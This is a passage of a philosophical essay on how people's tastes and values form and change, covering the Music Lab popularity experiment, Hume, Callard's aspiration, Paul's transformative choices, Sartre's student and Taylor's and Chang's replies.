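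In this design, listeners in the same world may agree because they follow each other, but they cannot see the choices made in other worlds. If the same song ranks first in all eight worlds, the reason must be the song itself or tastes that the listeners already shared.

For each song, the researchers calculated its share m of all downloads in each world, then took the average gap between worlds:

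u = the sum of |m in one world − m in the other| over all pairs of worlds ÷ the number of pairs

Eight worlds make 28 pairs. For a simpler example, suppose there were only three worlds, and a song got 6% of downloads in one, 2% in another and 1% in the last. The gaps are 4, 5 and 1 percentage points, so u, their average, is about 3.3 points. That is large, since the average song's share is 1 ÷ 48, or about 2.1%. Shares would vary somewhat by chance even if listeners didn't influence each other. The researchers measured this chance variation by randomly splitting the independent listeners into two halves 1,000 times and comparing the halves.

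A song's share varied more between worlds than between the halves, and it varied even more when the website ranked the songs by popularity. The gap between hits and failures was also wider in every world than among independent listeners.

Success still depended partly on how well a song did among independent listeners. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Duncan Watts wrote in the *New York Times* in 2007 that a song in the independent listeners' top five had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a world, compared with about 10% by luck. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

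*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment in which 12,207 people used a similar website that showed the songs' true popularity ranking in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

Seeing other people's choices made members of the same world agree more with each other and increased the differences between worlds. Anyone in the world where "Lockdown" came first would have seen what looked like strong evidence that it was the best song.

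But the download counts may not have changed what anyone enjoyed. Participants saw the counts before deciding what to play, and at least half of them played no more than one song. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2012 and concluded that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If so, listeners in different worlds mostly had similar tastes but tried different songs. Some would have missed songs they'd have loved, just as the imaginary shopper Alice never tries a banana.

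Salganik and colleagues define a song's quality as its success among independent listeners, but acknowledge that this success also reflects the existing tastes of the people they recruited. About four fifths of them lived in the United States, and most were under 25. A different group might have produced a different top five, even if its members hadn't copied each other.

### Hume's practised judges

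In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume argued that some people judge art better than others. He thought a good critic needs sound understanding, a delicate sense for small differences, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all of these, and the joint verdict of those who do is his standard of taste. Hume also recommended returning to a work before judging it, because a first encounter is too hurried to show how its parts fit together.

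Hume would expect repeated viewing to help only someone who looks carefully, and two seconds at the start of a lecture is too short for that. Still, Cutting found that students preferred the better-known picture 59% of the time whether or not they had studied art history. If the better-known pictures were better, and art history courses improved judgement, we would expect the courses to have made some difference. But the pictures in each pair may have been about equally good, and one or two courses would hardly make someone a critic by Hume's standards.

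Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key shows that both men were right, and it would have shown this even if no one else could taste the leather or iron. Critics can agree that a painting is good, but there is usually nothing like the key to check their judgment against.

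Hume relied on time instead. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, and people still admired him in Paris and London. Cutting's account of canons weakens this argument, since a work could stay admired for centuries partly because people keep copying and teaching it. Homer has had only one history, so we cannot make the kind of comparison that Music Lab made across eight. The closest substitute for a second history is a work that people forgot and later came to admire. Vermeer was little known outside the Netherlands for most of two centuries, so long familiarity cannot explain why people came to admire him in the nineteenth century. His revival is only weak evidence of quality, though, because influential critics promoted him, and nobody has counted the forgotten painters who stayed forgotten.

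A better test would show two groups of people different sets of paintings for months, then give both groups plenty of time with all the paintings. If each group still preferred the paintings it saw first, that would count against the view that exposure reveals quality. If the groups ended up agreeing, and especially if both came to dislike pictures they had seen most often, it would be hard to argue that exposure alone had produced their liking.

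Even then, people from one culture would have grown up with similar posters, picture books and teachers, so they might agree because of that shared exposure, just as students from one conservatory might agree because of their shared training. If viewers from cultures with very different art also came to prefer the same paintings, we could conclude that the preference did not depend on earlier exposure to one culture's art.

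But even universal human agreement would not show that the paintings were good apart from human responses. Nearly everyone in every culture likes sugar, but that does not show that sugar would be delicious if no one could taste it. Cats cannot taste its sweetness, and they are not making a mistake. Hume held that beauty belongs to the viewer's feelings, and that some things are naturally suited to arouse those feelings in people. If he was right, a viewer who slowly comes to love a painting may have learned something about how it suits her, much as the woman with the celeriac soup learned something about her palate.

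## A student who wants to love classical music: acquiring a value one does not yet have

The students in Cutting's lectures saw Caillebotte's paintings for a couple of seconds at a time, and some of their preferences changed, though they weren't trying to like the pictures. Other people work to acquire a love they lack. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who wants to love classical music. The student seeks her music teacher's approval, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't back out and see a film instead, and pinches herself to stay awake during the concert. Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*.

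The student may already believe that classical music is valuable. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, argues that valuing something takes more than believing it to be valuable. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, she says that someone who values a thing also responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks these responses are warranted. If Callard's mother spent a great deal on a trip to Germany to hear an opera, her love of opera would explain it. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, and people who know her would be mystified if she went. The music student likewise believes that classical music is valuable, and wants to love it as Callard's mother loves opera.

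### The dilemma of self-creation

Callard adapts a dilemma that the philosopher Galen Strawson used in 1994 to attack the idea of moral responsibility. Either the student's new value follows from values she already has, or it doesn't. Suppose she wants to be at ease among her educated colleagues and sees that loving music would help. Then she has only worked out how to pursue an end she already had. Suppose instead that nothing she cared about gave her a reason to love music, and she came to love it on a whim or because her flatmate practised the violin. Then she did not bring about the change in her values herself.

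More complicated stories have the same problem. Perhaps the student used to hate classical music and overcame her hatred for the sake of her colleagues. But she could have given up on her colleagues instead. If she kept them because she cared about them more than she hated the music, she was acting on a value she already had. If she had no such reason, her choice was arbitrary. We could also say that she created a value earlier and has been working out its consequences ever since. But then we have to explain how she created that one, and if we keep going back, we reach an infant who could not have created any values.

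She also cannot acquire the value just by approving of it. After reviewing everything else she cares about, she might conclude that she ought to love classical music. She would then have a new opinion about what she should value, but she would still be bored when she listened to a symphony.

So if the student's new value follows from her old ones, she finds something they already implied. If it doesn't, something other than her makes the new value in her.

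### Acting on a reason one knows to be incomplete

Callard thinks there is another possibility, and her solution starts from two requirements. The student's earlier and later selves must be connected, meaning that the standards for judging one depend on the other. And the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. Callard proposes that, in aspiration, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one.

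The student begins with an inkling of the music's value. Perhaps one performance moved her, and she suspects she missed most of what was good about it. She takes a music class for what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, which stands in for a better reason she expects to grasp later. Part of the reason already makes sense to her, such as wanting to please her teacher or having promised herself a chocolate bar at the end of the opera. The rest is the value of the music itself, which she will fully appreciate only if she comes to love it. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she can answer, but her answer will not satisfy her. Callard adds that the same uncertainty affects everything she does for the class, even buying a bus pass to get there.

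To judge whether the student is acting well, we have to consider the person she is trying to become. Pinching yourself to stay awake is normally a sign that you don't appreciate the music. It counts as a response to the music's value only because the student is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching herself. She therefore hopes that her future self would approve of what she is doing now, rather than asking whether that self will meet her present standards.

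Callard claims only that the student's later love of music makes her earlier reasons good ones, not that the future causes the past. The student's present inkling and desires cause her to go to the class, and the class helps to cause her later love. Similarly, a beginner's clumsy French sentences help to produce her later fluency, but we judge them by how fluent speakers talk.

One objection is that a student who dies halfway through the course seems to have had just as good a reason to attend as a classmate who finishes, even though her later self never exists. It would be simpler to say that the value of music guided both of them from the start. Callard replies that music guides the student in an odd way, through pinches and a teacher's approval, which we can recognise as a response to music only by thinking of the full appreciation it is meant to lead to. That seems right, but it shows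 only that we need the idea of a music lover. Her teacher, who already loves music, could supply the standard as well as her future self could, just as people who are already fluent can for a student of French.

### Giving up vegetarianism and taking up Classics

Callard contrasts aspiration with *self-cultivation*, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. In an example from her own life, she was visiting relatives in Hungary and decided that refusing their meat dishes made her a bad guest. She stopped being a vegetarian and even tried to enjoy the meat, because she thought a good guest takes pleasure in what she is offered. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain.

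In her early twenties Callard also entered a doctoral programme in Classics. If asked what she wanted from it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In her better moments she began to see the point, and felt grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts. She did not stay a classicist, and calls this career "brief and doomed".

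Stigler and Becker could treat the classicist as a self-cultivator too, since she already wanted a fulfilling life. But such a broad wish doesn't explain why she cared about getting the Greek right.

Acquiring a new value calls for a different kind of help than satisfying a desire one already has. A patient who doesn't know how to cure her illness still knows that she wants a cure, and she can leave the rest to a doctor. The music student's teacher can't appreciate the music for her, and until she learns to appreciate it herself, she can't be certain that she wants to. Callard also discusses the philosopher Jean Hampton's example of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He needed courage, but Callard observes that he had very little to learn about what he valued. In this report's terms, he found an old value and acted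 on it.

### What the student learns and what she makes

Aspiration resembles learning because the student can get things wrong. She may sit through a slow movement waiting for a tune and miss the changes in harmony. She expects to understand more next year than she does now, and she lets people who know more correct her. Years later she may say she was after this all along. Callard thinks this would be true, but only because she had come across the music before she knew exactly what it was.

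Aspiration also resembles making, because the student's effort produces the person who will judge whether it was worthwhile. Callard denies that the student must already have a true self to discover. While the student aspires, there may be "as yet, no real you". If the student had spent the same years on chess, she might have come to love chess and looked back on those years with equal satisfaction.

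Much of what the student learns about music is true whether or not she comes to love it. The second voice in a fugue enters in a certain bar even if she doesn't hear it, and a teacher can test whether she does. But her love of music did not exist before she worked for it, so she made it. It is harder to say whether she also learns that music is *worth* loving. If its worth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, she can discover it as she can discover the fugue's structure. If its worth does depend on them, she has gained knowledge of music and a new attitude to it, but the new attitude is no more accurate than the old one.

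### Vampires and first children

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem in 2014, about choices that people have to make all at once. In her example, you have a single chance to become a vampire, and all your friends who have done it say they love it. Paul thinks you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you become one. Becoming one would also change your core preferences, so you might come to love things you now find disgusting. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches you something you could not otherwise know and also changes your core preferences. She thinks having a first child is a real example.

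Such choices are a problem for anyone who wants to decide by calculating expected utility. A couple might be able to estimate how likely their relationship and income are to last. But they also need to know how good life with a child would be for them, and Paul thinks people normally find out such things by imagining themselves in the situation, which does not work here. She does not think surveys of other parents solve the problem, because averages give too little detail about what the experience would be like for this couple. She also thinks a choice based only on such data would not be authentic.

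Paul proposes that the couple ask whether they want to *discover* what being parents is like, and who they would become, instead of guessing whether they would enjoy it. She calls the value of this discovery *revelatory*. The couple can know now whether they want to make it, much as someone can want to find out how durian tastes without knowing whether she will like it.

But the wish to discover something is rarely a good enough reason to change one's whole life, since a person would also discover a great deal by going to prison. The philosophers Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson object that most people care about many things besides how an experience feels. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli show how these other concerns can settle a decision. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood would be like. Her partner wants a child,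 and money favours neither option, so each gets half of its weight. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Even if parenthood turned out to be miserable, remaining childless would score at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. This reasoning works only if the unknown experience has a modest weight, and becoming a parent might change the weights.

Paul's proposal also conflicts with her own account of authenticity. She thinks an authentic choice requires imagining what the outcomes would be like, but a couple can want to discover what parenthood is like without being able to imagine it.

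Choosing for the sake of discovery is different from aspiring. Callard says that she was working to like Classics, not trying it out as one might try a new flavour of ice cream. Someone who only wanted to know what symphonies are like could stop after hearing a few. The aspiring student takes her boredom as a sign that she hasn't yet learned to listen. This helps her persevere when the music is good, but it would also keep her going if there were nothing to appreciate.

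### Whose preferences should judge the change

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats Paul's unknown utility much as Cyert and DeGroot treated a diner's unknown liking for a food. You average over the possible utilities, using the experiences of parents similar to you to estimate how likely each one is. This doesn't settle which of your preferences to use when they change, so Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of your past, present and possible future preferences.

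Suppose a woman grew up wanting a family and now prefers to travel, but if she had a child, she would prefer her child to travelling. The utilities and weights below are only illustrations.

| | Having a child | Travelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for her past self | 8 | 5 |
| Utility for her present self | 3 | 7 |
| Utility for the future self who has made this choice | 9 | 7 |
| Average with weights 0.2 (past), 0.5 (present), 0.3 (future) | 5.8 | 6.6 |
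| Average with weights 0.2 (past), 0.3 (present), 0.5 (future) | 7.0 | 6.6 |

She should travel under the first set of weights and have the child under the second. The method therefore depends on how much she should care about a future self who exists only if she chooses one way, and the utilities don't determine that. It also assumes that a 9 for the mother means as much as a 9 for the traveller. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks she should go by her present preferences alone, and so travel. But this is hard to accept if she is confident that in five years she would be glad to have a child and sorry not to have one.

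The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that every way of choosing between earlier and later preferences has a serious drawback. He points out that people have preferences about their preferences. Two gourmets may enjoy all the same dishes, yet only one would happily trade his love of food for a love of music. Voorhoeve's main example is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's outlook. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, the artist rates his present life at 0.8 and life as a contented banker at 0.3. The banker he could become would rate the banker's life at 1.

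If we judge each life by the preferences the artist would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores how much he now wants to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences instead, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But once he is a banker, we would be judging him by values he no longer holds, and would have to say that turning him back into an artist would do him good, even though he would hate the idea.

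Averaging over time does not avoid the problem. Suppose he has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. Life as a banker averages 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. Life as a struggling artist averages 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if he rates it at 0 once he is a banker. So evening classes that restored his love of art would count as good for him, although he sees no value in them. On these figures, that would remain true until he had held a banker's preferences for fifteen years. Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and the ability to develop the tastes one wants.

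The music student already wants to become a music lover, and if she succeeds she will be glad that she did. Because her earlier and later preferences both favour the change, she does not face the artist's conflict. But this agreement does not show that she has come to see something true, because someone can also want to adopt a worthless way of life and be glad afterwards that they did.

### The convert who also sees better

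Suppose a man joins a small sect. The leader's talks bore him at first, but he suspects they contain something he can't yet grasp. He gets up at four to chant, tries to please the older members, and stays away from friends who might distract him. Two years later he says he sees what he used to be blind to, and he pities the person he was. He has done everything the student did. If her later view of her efforts shows that they were worthwhile, his later view seems to show that his were too.

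The convert's report is poor evidence because he would probably have made it even if the sect's way of life weren't valuable. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that it is valuable. Suppose also that 95% of those who complete the training would say they now see better if it is, and 90% would say so if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one such report raises the probability only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. The student's report would also be weak evidence if nearly everyone who sits through three years of concerts says they were worth it.

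One reply is to look at how the person changed. Voorhoeve allows that coercion, oppression or the subversion of someone's thinking may discredit her later view of her own welfare. This covers a leader who keeps recruits exhausted and frightened, but not obviously the man described here, who chose each step himself and avoided his friends much as the student avoided the cinema. Callard gives a better clue when she says that aspirants gradually lean less on their helpers, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. A music student who can eventually disagree with her teacher about a performance has gained her own judgement, while a convert who still has to ask the leader what to think has not. But some converts do become independent and remain just as devoted after the leader has died.

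Callard has another reply, because she holds that the contrast between aspiration and self-cultivation applies only to changes for the better. If the sect's way of life is worthless, the convert has not aspired in her sense, however much it felt like aspiring. But we then need a standard other than his later self's judgment to tell whether he changed for the better, since his later self is sure that he did. The same must be true of the student. Her later self can be the standard for her earlier efforts only if it is right about music, and its confidence can't establish that.

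The student has learned to tell two performances of a sonata apart by ear, which is weak evidence that the music is worth loving. A skilled astrologer can also spot differences between birth charts that a beginner would miss, and this does not make astrology worth a lifetime's devotion. The views of people who learned to make the same distinctions and then gave the practice up would be better evidence. If former music students still think music is worth loving, and former members of the sect think they were fooled, we have some reason to treat the two cases differently.

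### Values that could have turned out otherwise

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, draws a more modest conclusion, taking transformative experience and aspiration as evidence that human values are malleable. The convert's case supports that claim as well as the student's does, because the claim doesn't depend on whether either of them changed for the better.

Ammann thinks a person's values have really changed only if they could have developed differently. Otherwise, we might say that a fixed, hidden value had merely emerged. In her example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that a powerful state is the best protection against violence. The early feeling makes some adult values more likely than others but does not determine which the child will hold. Like Dietrich and List, Ammann finds it implausible that people already have attitudes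 to situations they have never considered.

Someone who believes that values are fixed could say that a man who learns to love poetry always wanted pleasure. Ammann replies that this aim is too broad to predict whether he will also come to like jazz.

Her argument makes it unlikely that the convert was already devoted to the sect, since he might have joined a choir instead. But he may still have found something, just as a walker can find a waterfall that he would have missed on another path. Although the convert's values were new, we still have to ask whether what he came to value was worth valuing.

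### Whether a value can be doubted

The convert would be safer if he could doubt his values as he can doubt his beliefs. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Callard and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about whether this is possible. Hanson argues that people pick up most of what is in their heads quickly and carelessly, from parents, films and friends, so they should be open to revising all of it. He says they can't question everything at once, but they can hold some values fixed while they examine others, as they do with beliefs.

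Callard answers that to doubt something is to ask whether it is true. A person can doubt the belief that music is good in this way, but not the desires and emotions that are also part of valuing it. She thinks people control their values mainly by adding to them. They come to care more about something they had underrated, and other things then matter less. As a student she collected books, until she realised that she really valued the ideas in them. If there were a pill that changed people's values, Callard would not count taking it as the person's own work, just as she would not count taking a pill that implanted beliefs as reasoning.

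Hanson thinks this is only one of many methods. People can also spend time with those whose values they would like to share, look for inconsistencies between their choices, or find out what their values lead to. He came to care less about conventional signs of success partly because he met people who had them and saw how little they got out of them. Callard describes this change as coming to care more about insight. Both descriptions may be true, but his disappointment with what success had brought those people seems to have contributed to the change.

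Hanson's methods could help the convert even if Callard is right about what doubt is. Suppose he learns that the leader copied the sacred texts from a novel and spends the members' savings on racehorses. If his devotion then fades, it rested at least partly on beliefs he could doubt. If it survives, more facts about the leader will probably not change his mind. In that case, his sister might do better to follow Callard's advice and invite him to dinner, hoping he will start to care again about the people he left.

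## Sartre's student: moral choice compared with painting a picture

The convert's sister could hope that his old affection for his family would bring him home, but such affection may not settle what to do when it is one side of a conflict. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the pupil wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. His father leaned towards collaboration with the Germans. His mother lived alone with the pupil, who was her only consolation, and he knew that she would despair if he left.

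The two courses also differed in how certain they were to do good. Whatever he did for his mother would help her. If he set out for England, he might wait indefinitely in a camp in Spain, or end up filling in forms in an office in Algiers. But by going he would be acting for a whole nation rather than one person.

Sartre told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." He thought there was no fact to find about what the student ought to do, and that the student would make the value he acted on.

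### Where the student looked for an answer

Sartre considers where the student might have found guidance. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but his mother and the soldiers are both his neighbours, and both roads are hard. Under Kant's ethics, he should treat people as ends and never merely as means, but he risks treating the men fighting on his behalf as means if he stays, and his mother as a means if he goes. He could ask a priest, but some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated, so he would already be deciding what advice to get when he chose which priest to ask.

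This shows that general rules didn't settle the student's case, but something else might have. Similarly, a bridge has a height even if a road atlas omits it and leaves a lorry driver unsure whether he can get under it.

The student proposed to follow his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up revenge and adventure for her, he would stay. Sartre objects that the student can tell whether he loves her that much only by staying, so he can't use the strength of his love to decide. Sartre adds that our actions form our feelings, and that acting as if we love someone and loving them are nearly the same thing.

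The experiments on choice give this last claim some support, though choosing an art print moved it only slightly in people's rankings. The claim that a feeling has no strength until someone acts on it is harder to accept, since the woman with the celeriac was disposed to enjoy it before she took a bite. Sartre rejects this way of thinking about people. He says that there is no love apart from the deeds of love, just as Racine's genius lies entirely in the tragedies he wrote. But the student had presumably been doing things for his mother for years, and those were deeds too. They could not show whether he loved her more than he wanted to fight, because he had never had to give up one for the other, and there may have been no answer to that question yet.

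### A picture that nobody has specified

Critics complained that if people invent their values, it doesn't matter what they choose. Sartre replied by comparing moral choice to making a work of art. Nobody asks which picture a painter ought to paint, or blames him for ignoring rules laid down in advance. Like Collingwood and Tomas, Sartre denies that the artist has a finished work to aim at. We can still judge the picture once it exists, by its coherence and by how it relates to what the painter was trying to do. Sartre claims only that art and morality both require invention, and insists that he is not reducing morality to beauty.

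The comparison rebuts the charge that a choice made without a rule must be a whim. A painter may follow no rule when he puts a patch of red in one corner, but the blues and greys he has already painted can give him a good reason to put it there. Similarly, the student could ask which choice made more sense of his life so far.

But the student's choice can hurt his mother, while a painter who spoils a canvas can scrape it down and start again without harming it. Coherence is also not enough to make a life good. A man who informs on his neighbours to the occupying army, and arranges his friendships, career and opinions to match, might have a more coherent life than the student.

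Sartre thinks we can also criticise people on two other grounds. The first is self-deception. If the student claims that passion or duty forced him to go, he is hiding from himself that he chose. The second is moral. Sartre argues that once a person sees that all his values depend on his own freedom, the only foundation he can consistently want for them is freedom. He also argues that a person cannot aim at his own freedom without aiming at everyone else's. He illustrates this with two women from novels. Maggie Tulliver, in *The Mill on the Floss*, gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else. La Sanseverina, in *The Charterhouse of Parma*, would have sacrificed the fiancée. Sartre considers their moralities opposed but equivalent, because both women aim at freedom.

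On this basis Sartre could condemn the informer, who helps to take away other people's freedom. But the argument has a gap. Everything I value depends on my having air, but it doesn't follow that I must value air for its own sake, let alone care whether you have any. And if Sartre could fill the gap, he would have found a value that binds people whether or not they choose it. The student would not have had to invent all his values, though he would still have had to decide whose freedom to help first.

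### The Romantics and Nietzsche

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin traced the idea that people create values as artists create works to the Romantics, especially those in Germany. In his 1965 lectures, later published as *The Roots of Romanticism*, he said that most earlier Western thinkers had assumed that questions about how to live have true answers, that people can in principle find them, and that the answers are compatible. Those thinkers disagreed about whether to look for the answers in scripture, nature or reason, while some Romantics denied that there were any answers to find.

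Berlin illustrated the change with the wars of religion. A sixteenth-century Catholic would not have admired a Protestant for dying sincerely for his beliefs, because he thought the beliefs were false and that sincerity made them more dangerous. By the 1820s, many people admired anyone who sacrificed himself for an ideal, almost regardless of what the ideal was. This makes sense if an ideal is like a work of art, because we value integrity in an artist and do not ask whether his symphony is correct.

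In *The Gay Science* (1882), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that nature has no value in itself and that humans gave it whatever value it has. He praised the rare art of giving style to one's character by surveying one's strengths and weaknesses and fitting them into an artistic plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has more recently taken up this idea of self-creation. But Nietzsche also said that people who want to create themselves must become physicists, meaning they must discover what is lawful and necessary in the world. Similarly, Sartre's student had to find out whether he could get across Spain, even if he was inventing his values.

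Berlin took from the Romantics the lesson that real values can conflict, so that no choice satisfies them all. He did not conclude that people make up values as they please. The two ideas are easy to confuse in the student's case. Even if no single answer was correct, it would not follow that the student invented the importance of his mother's happiness.

### Two claims the student did not choose

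Charles Taylor used the student's predicament against Sartre in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he later revised as *What is human agency?* (1985), according to Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018). Taylor objects that the student has a dilemma only because his mother and the war both already have a claim on him. If his choice created those claims, he could end his agony at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer held. He could just as easily create an agonising dilemma about whether to get an ice cream.

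Taylor's distinction between *weak* and *strong* evaluation explains why the ice cream is different. Someone who picks vanilla over strawberry because she feels like it is evaluating weakly, and she has nothing to explain if she wants strawberry tomorrow. Meijer contrasts this with a person eating an ice cream on the beach who sees a child drowning. The person thinks the wish to save the child is worthier than the wish to finish the ice cream, and if she ever stopped caring about drowning children, she would think something had gone wrong with her. Taylor's student evaluates strongly in this sense, and even if he neglects his mother, he can't make her stop mattering by deciding that she doesn't.

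In *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, Cohen (2008) defends Sartre against Taylor. He argues that Taylor assumes a self that already has settled commitments before it weighs the options and chooses, whereas for Sartre a person is at first only the power to choose. But Cohen thinks people use this radical freedom only occasionally, and he concedes that the student did not choose the two ends he is torn between and only has to reject one of them. That concession is enough for Taylor's argument, because it means choice can't be the source of everything the student values.

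Taylor's objection leaves open how the claims arose. People can make things they can't unmake at will, such as a promise or a smoking habit. Perhaps the student's devotion to his mother grew from thousands of small acts of kindness, each of which he could have omitted. In that case he made the devotion over many years and found it already there when he had to decide. Sartre could accept this, but he could hardly say that the student chose his devotion from the start, because a small child loves his mother before he can choose anything.

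### Finding the right words

Taylor also explained how someone can partly make a value without inventing it. A person often starts with only a vague sense that something matters. When she *articulates* this sense, or puts it into words, she tries to be faithful to it, but the words also change it. In one of Taylor's examples, a man struggling with obesity stops seeing his problem as a matter of dignity and comes to see it as a matter of how much satisfaction he gets overall. This changes how he experiences the struggle.

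Suppose the student first says that he wants revenge, then that he owes something to France. The second description might steady him. It might also lead him to care about things he had ignored, such as what sort of country he wants after the war. To that extent, he would have made the value by describing it.

But he could also be wrong about his own motive. Sartre mentions the young man's longing for action and adventure, and what he called duty may have been mostly a wish to leave a sad house. One test would be to offer him dull but useful work for the Resistance a few streets from his mother's home. If he lost interest at once, "duty to France" was probably the wrong name for what he felt. Taylor thought such mistakes are worse than ordinary errors, because a wrong description of a feeling shapes the feeling. An astronomer who miscounts Saturn's moons does not change Saturn, but a student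 who persuades himself that he is a patriot may go to war, learn to talk like his comrades, and end up distorting a feeling he might have understood.

It isn't obvious what counts as a distortion here. If the student's description changes his feeling, he can no longer compare the two, and if he really becomes a patriot, the description has come true. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor relies on articulation throughout his work but says far too little about what it is. One possible answer is that a distorted feeling tends not to fit its description completely. A man who calls his jealousy "concern for her safety" finds that he is no calmer when she is safe. As long as some mismatch remains, he can be wrong about his feeling. If none remains, he may have remade himself completely, and then his description is accurate even though it started as a mistake.

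### When the given reasons run out

Even an accurate description of both claims might not tell the student what to do. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, calls reasons that don't depend on our will *given* reasons. For the student, his mother's grief is a given reason to stay, and the occupation is a given reason to go. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and related papers, Chang argues that when given reasons fail to settle a choice, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing himself to it.

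Given reasons can run out even when the options are not equally good. If staying and going were exactly equal, any small improvement to one of them should settle the matter. Suppose the student learns that the wait in Spain will be a week shorter than he thought. This makes going slightly better than it was, but he would still be torn. Chang concludes from cases like this that two options can be *on a par*, which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. (Other philosophers think that the comparison is only vague, or that the person doesn't know which option is better.)

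This view is more modest than Sartre's. The student can't create a reason to abandon both his mother and the war and become a black marketeer, because his given reasons already rule that out. But if he commits himself to his mother, his commitment gives her claim more weight for him than it would have for another son in the same position. Committing himself differs from picking arbitrarily, as a shopper does between two identical tins of soup, and from drifting, as he would if he stayed because packing was too much trouble.

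One obvious worry is that the student could take the reason back. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a person who is bound only to himself isn't bound, because whoever can bind can also release. Suppose that on Monday the student commits himself to staying, and on Thursday a friend offers him a place on a boat. A commitment he can cancel just by wanting to go gives him no protection against the offer. If he can't cancel it that way, we need to explain what stops him.

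A defender of Chang can say that a reason may be real even though someone has the power to remove it. Parliament could repeal a speed limit next month, but drivers have to obey it today. The analogy is less reassuring in the student's case, because he can himself remove the reason that binds him. After he decides to stay, his mother may turn down an invitation to live with her sister because she is counting on him. That would make leaving worse, but it is a new given reason, and he would have it even if he had never committed to staying and had said he would only to keep her quiet.

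A better defence is that real commitments are hard to cancel. A man who is committed to his wife doesn't stop being committed each time he imagines living alone. To give up the commitment, he would have to change what he notices, hopes for and feels guilty about, which takes more than a decision. Making the commitment probably took more than a decision too. The student may say on Monday that he is committed, and learn that it was true only when he turns down the boat on Thursday. This seems the most plausible version of Chang's idea, and it is closer to Taylor's view than to the idea that the will creates reasons by command. It also lets a commitment make a difference even if it can later be given up, as a marriage can.

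On Cohen's simpler account, opting for something gives it some value for me just because I was the one who opted for it. He points out that people are pleased or ashamed when their actions turn out well or badly, but not when things merely happen to them. That is true, but a person can be ashamed of an action because it had no merit.

### Different people looking at one world

A *value realist* thinks that the happiness of the student's mother and the liberation of France are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are, and that the student can only recognise this. Realism seems to imply that people who see clearly should all value the same things. But it would be strange to insist that every young man in the student's position ought to have made the same choice, and stranger to say that everyone ought to prefer the same ice cream. Most realists therefore make an exception for personal tastes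 and projects. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that someone would have to be "dotty" to think that the value of such things lies in the objects themselves.

Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues that realists don't need this exception. In her example, several people enter a professor's study. The janitor sees a banana skin in the wastepaper basket that he will have to fish out. The professor sees that someone has disturbed his papers. A fellow botanist sees rare orchids from Borneo on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things because they have different expertise, but everything they notice is really in the room. Kirwin thinks that people likewise have different *value-expertise*. Because of upbringing, hearing or chance, one person can hear what is good in classical music and another is more easily moved by the blues.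 Neither is wrong, just as we don't say that a colour-blind person is mistaken or to blame for what he misses.

This doesn't mean that people can value just anything. A student who sees small pink elephants among the orchids has no special expertise in pink elephants. Kirwin also doesn't think that more time would always let one person appreciate everything. She believes she could learn to love opera, but that immersing herself in its bourgeois world would weaken her socialist commitments. Tolstoy, who found opera repulsive, had seen how badly a production treated its workers. Kirwin thinks he missed what is good about opera but clearly saw something its admirers tend to overlook.

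Kirwin supports her model by describing how a change of values feels. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth she had been unable to see, not that she had switched from being bored by big red squares to enjoying them. The man who joined the sect would describe his conversion in the same way, so the feeling alone is weak evidence. Kirwin anticipates part of this worry. If people were simply impressed by whatever they currently like, they would experience every change as an improvement, but she regards her own move from art-house films to crime series as a loss. This helps, but someone who still thought art-house films were superior and had only lost the patience to watch them would also report a loss.

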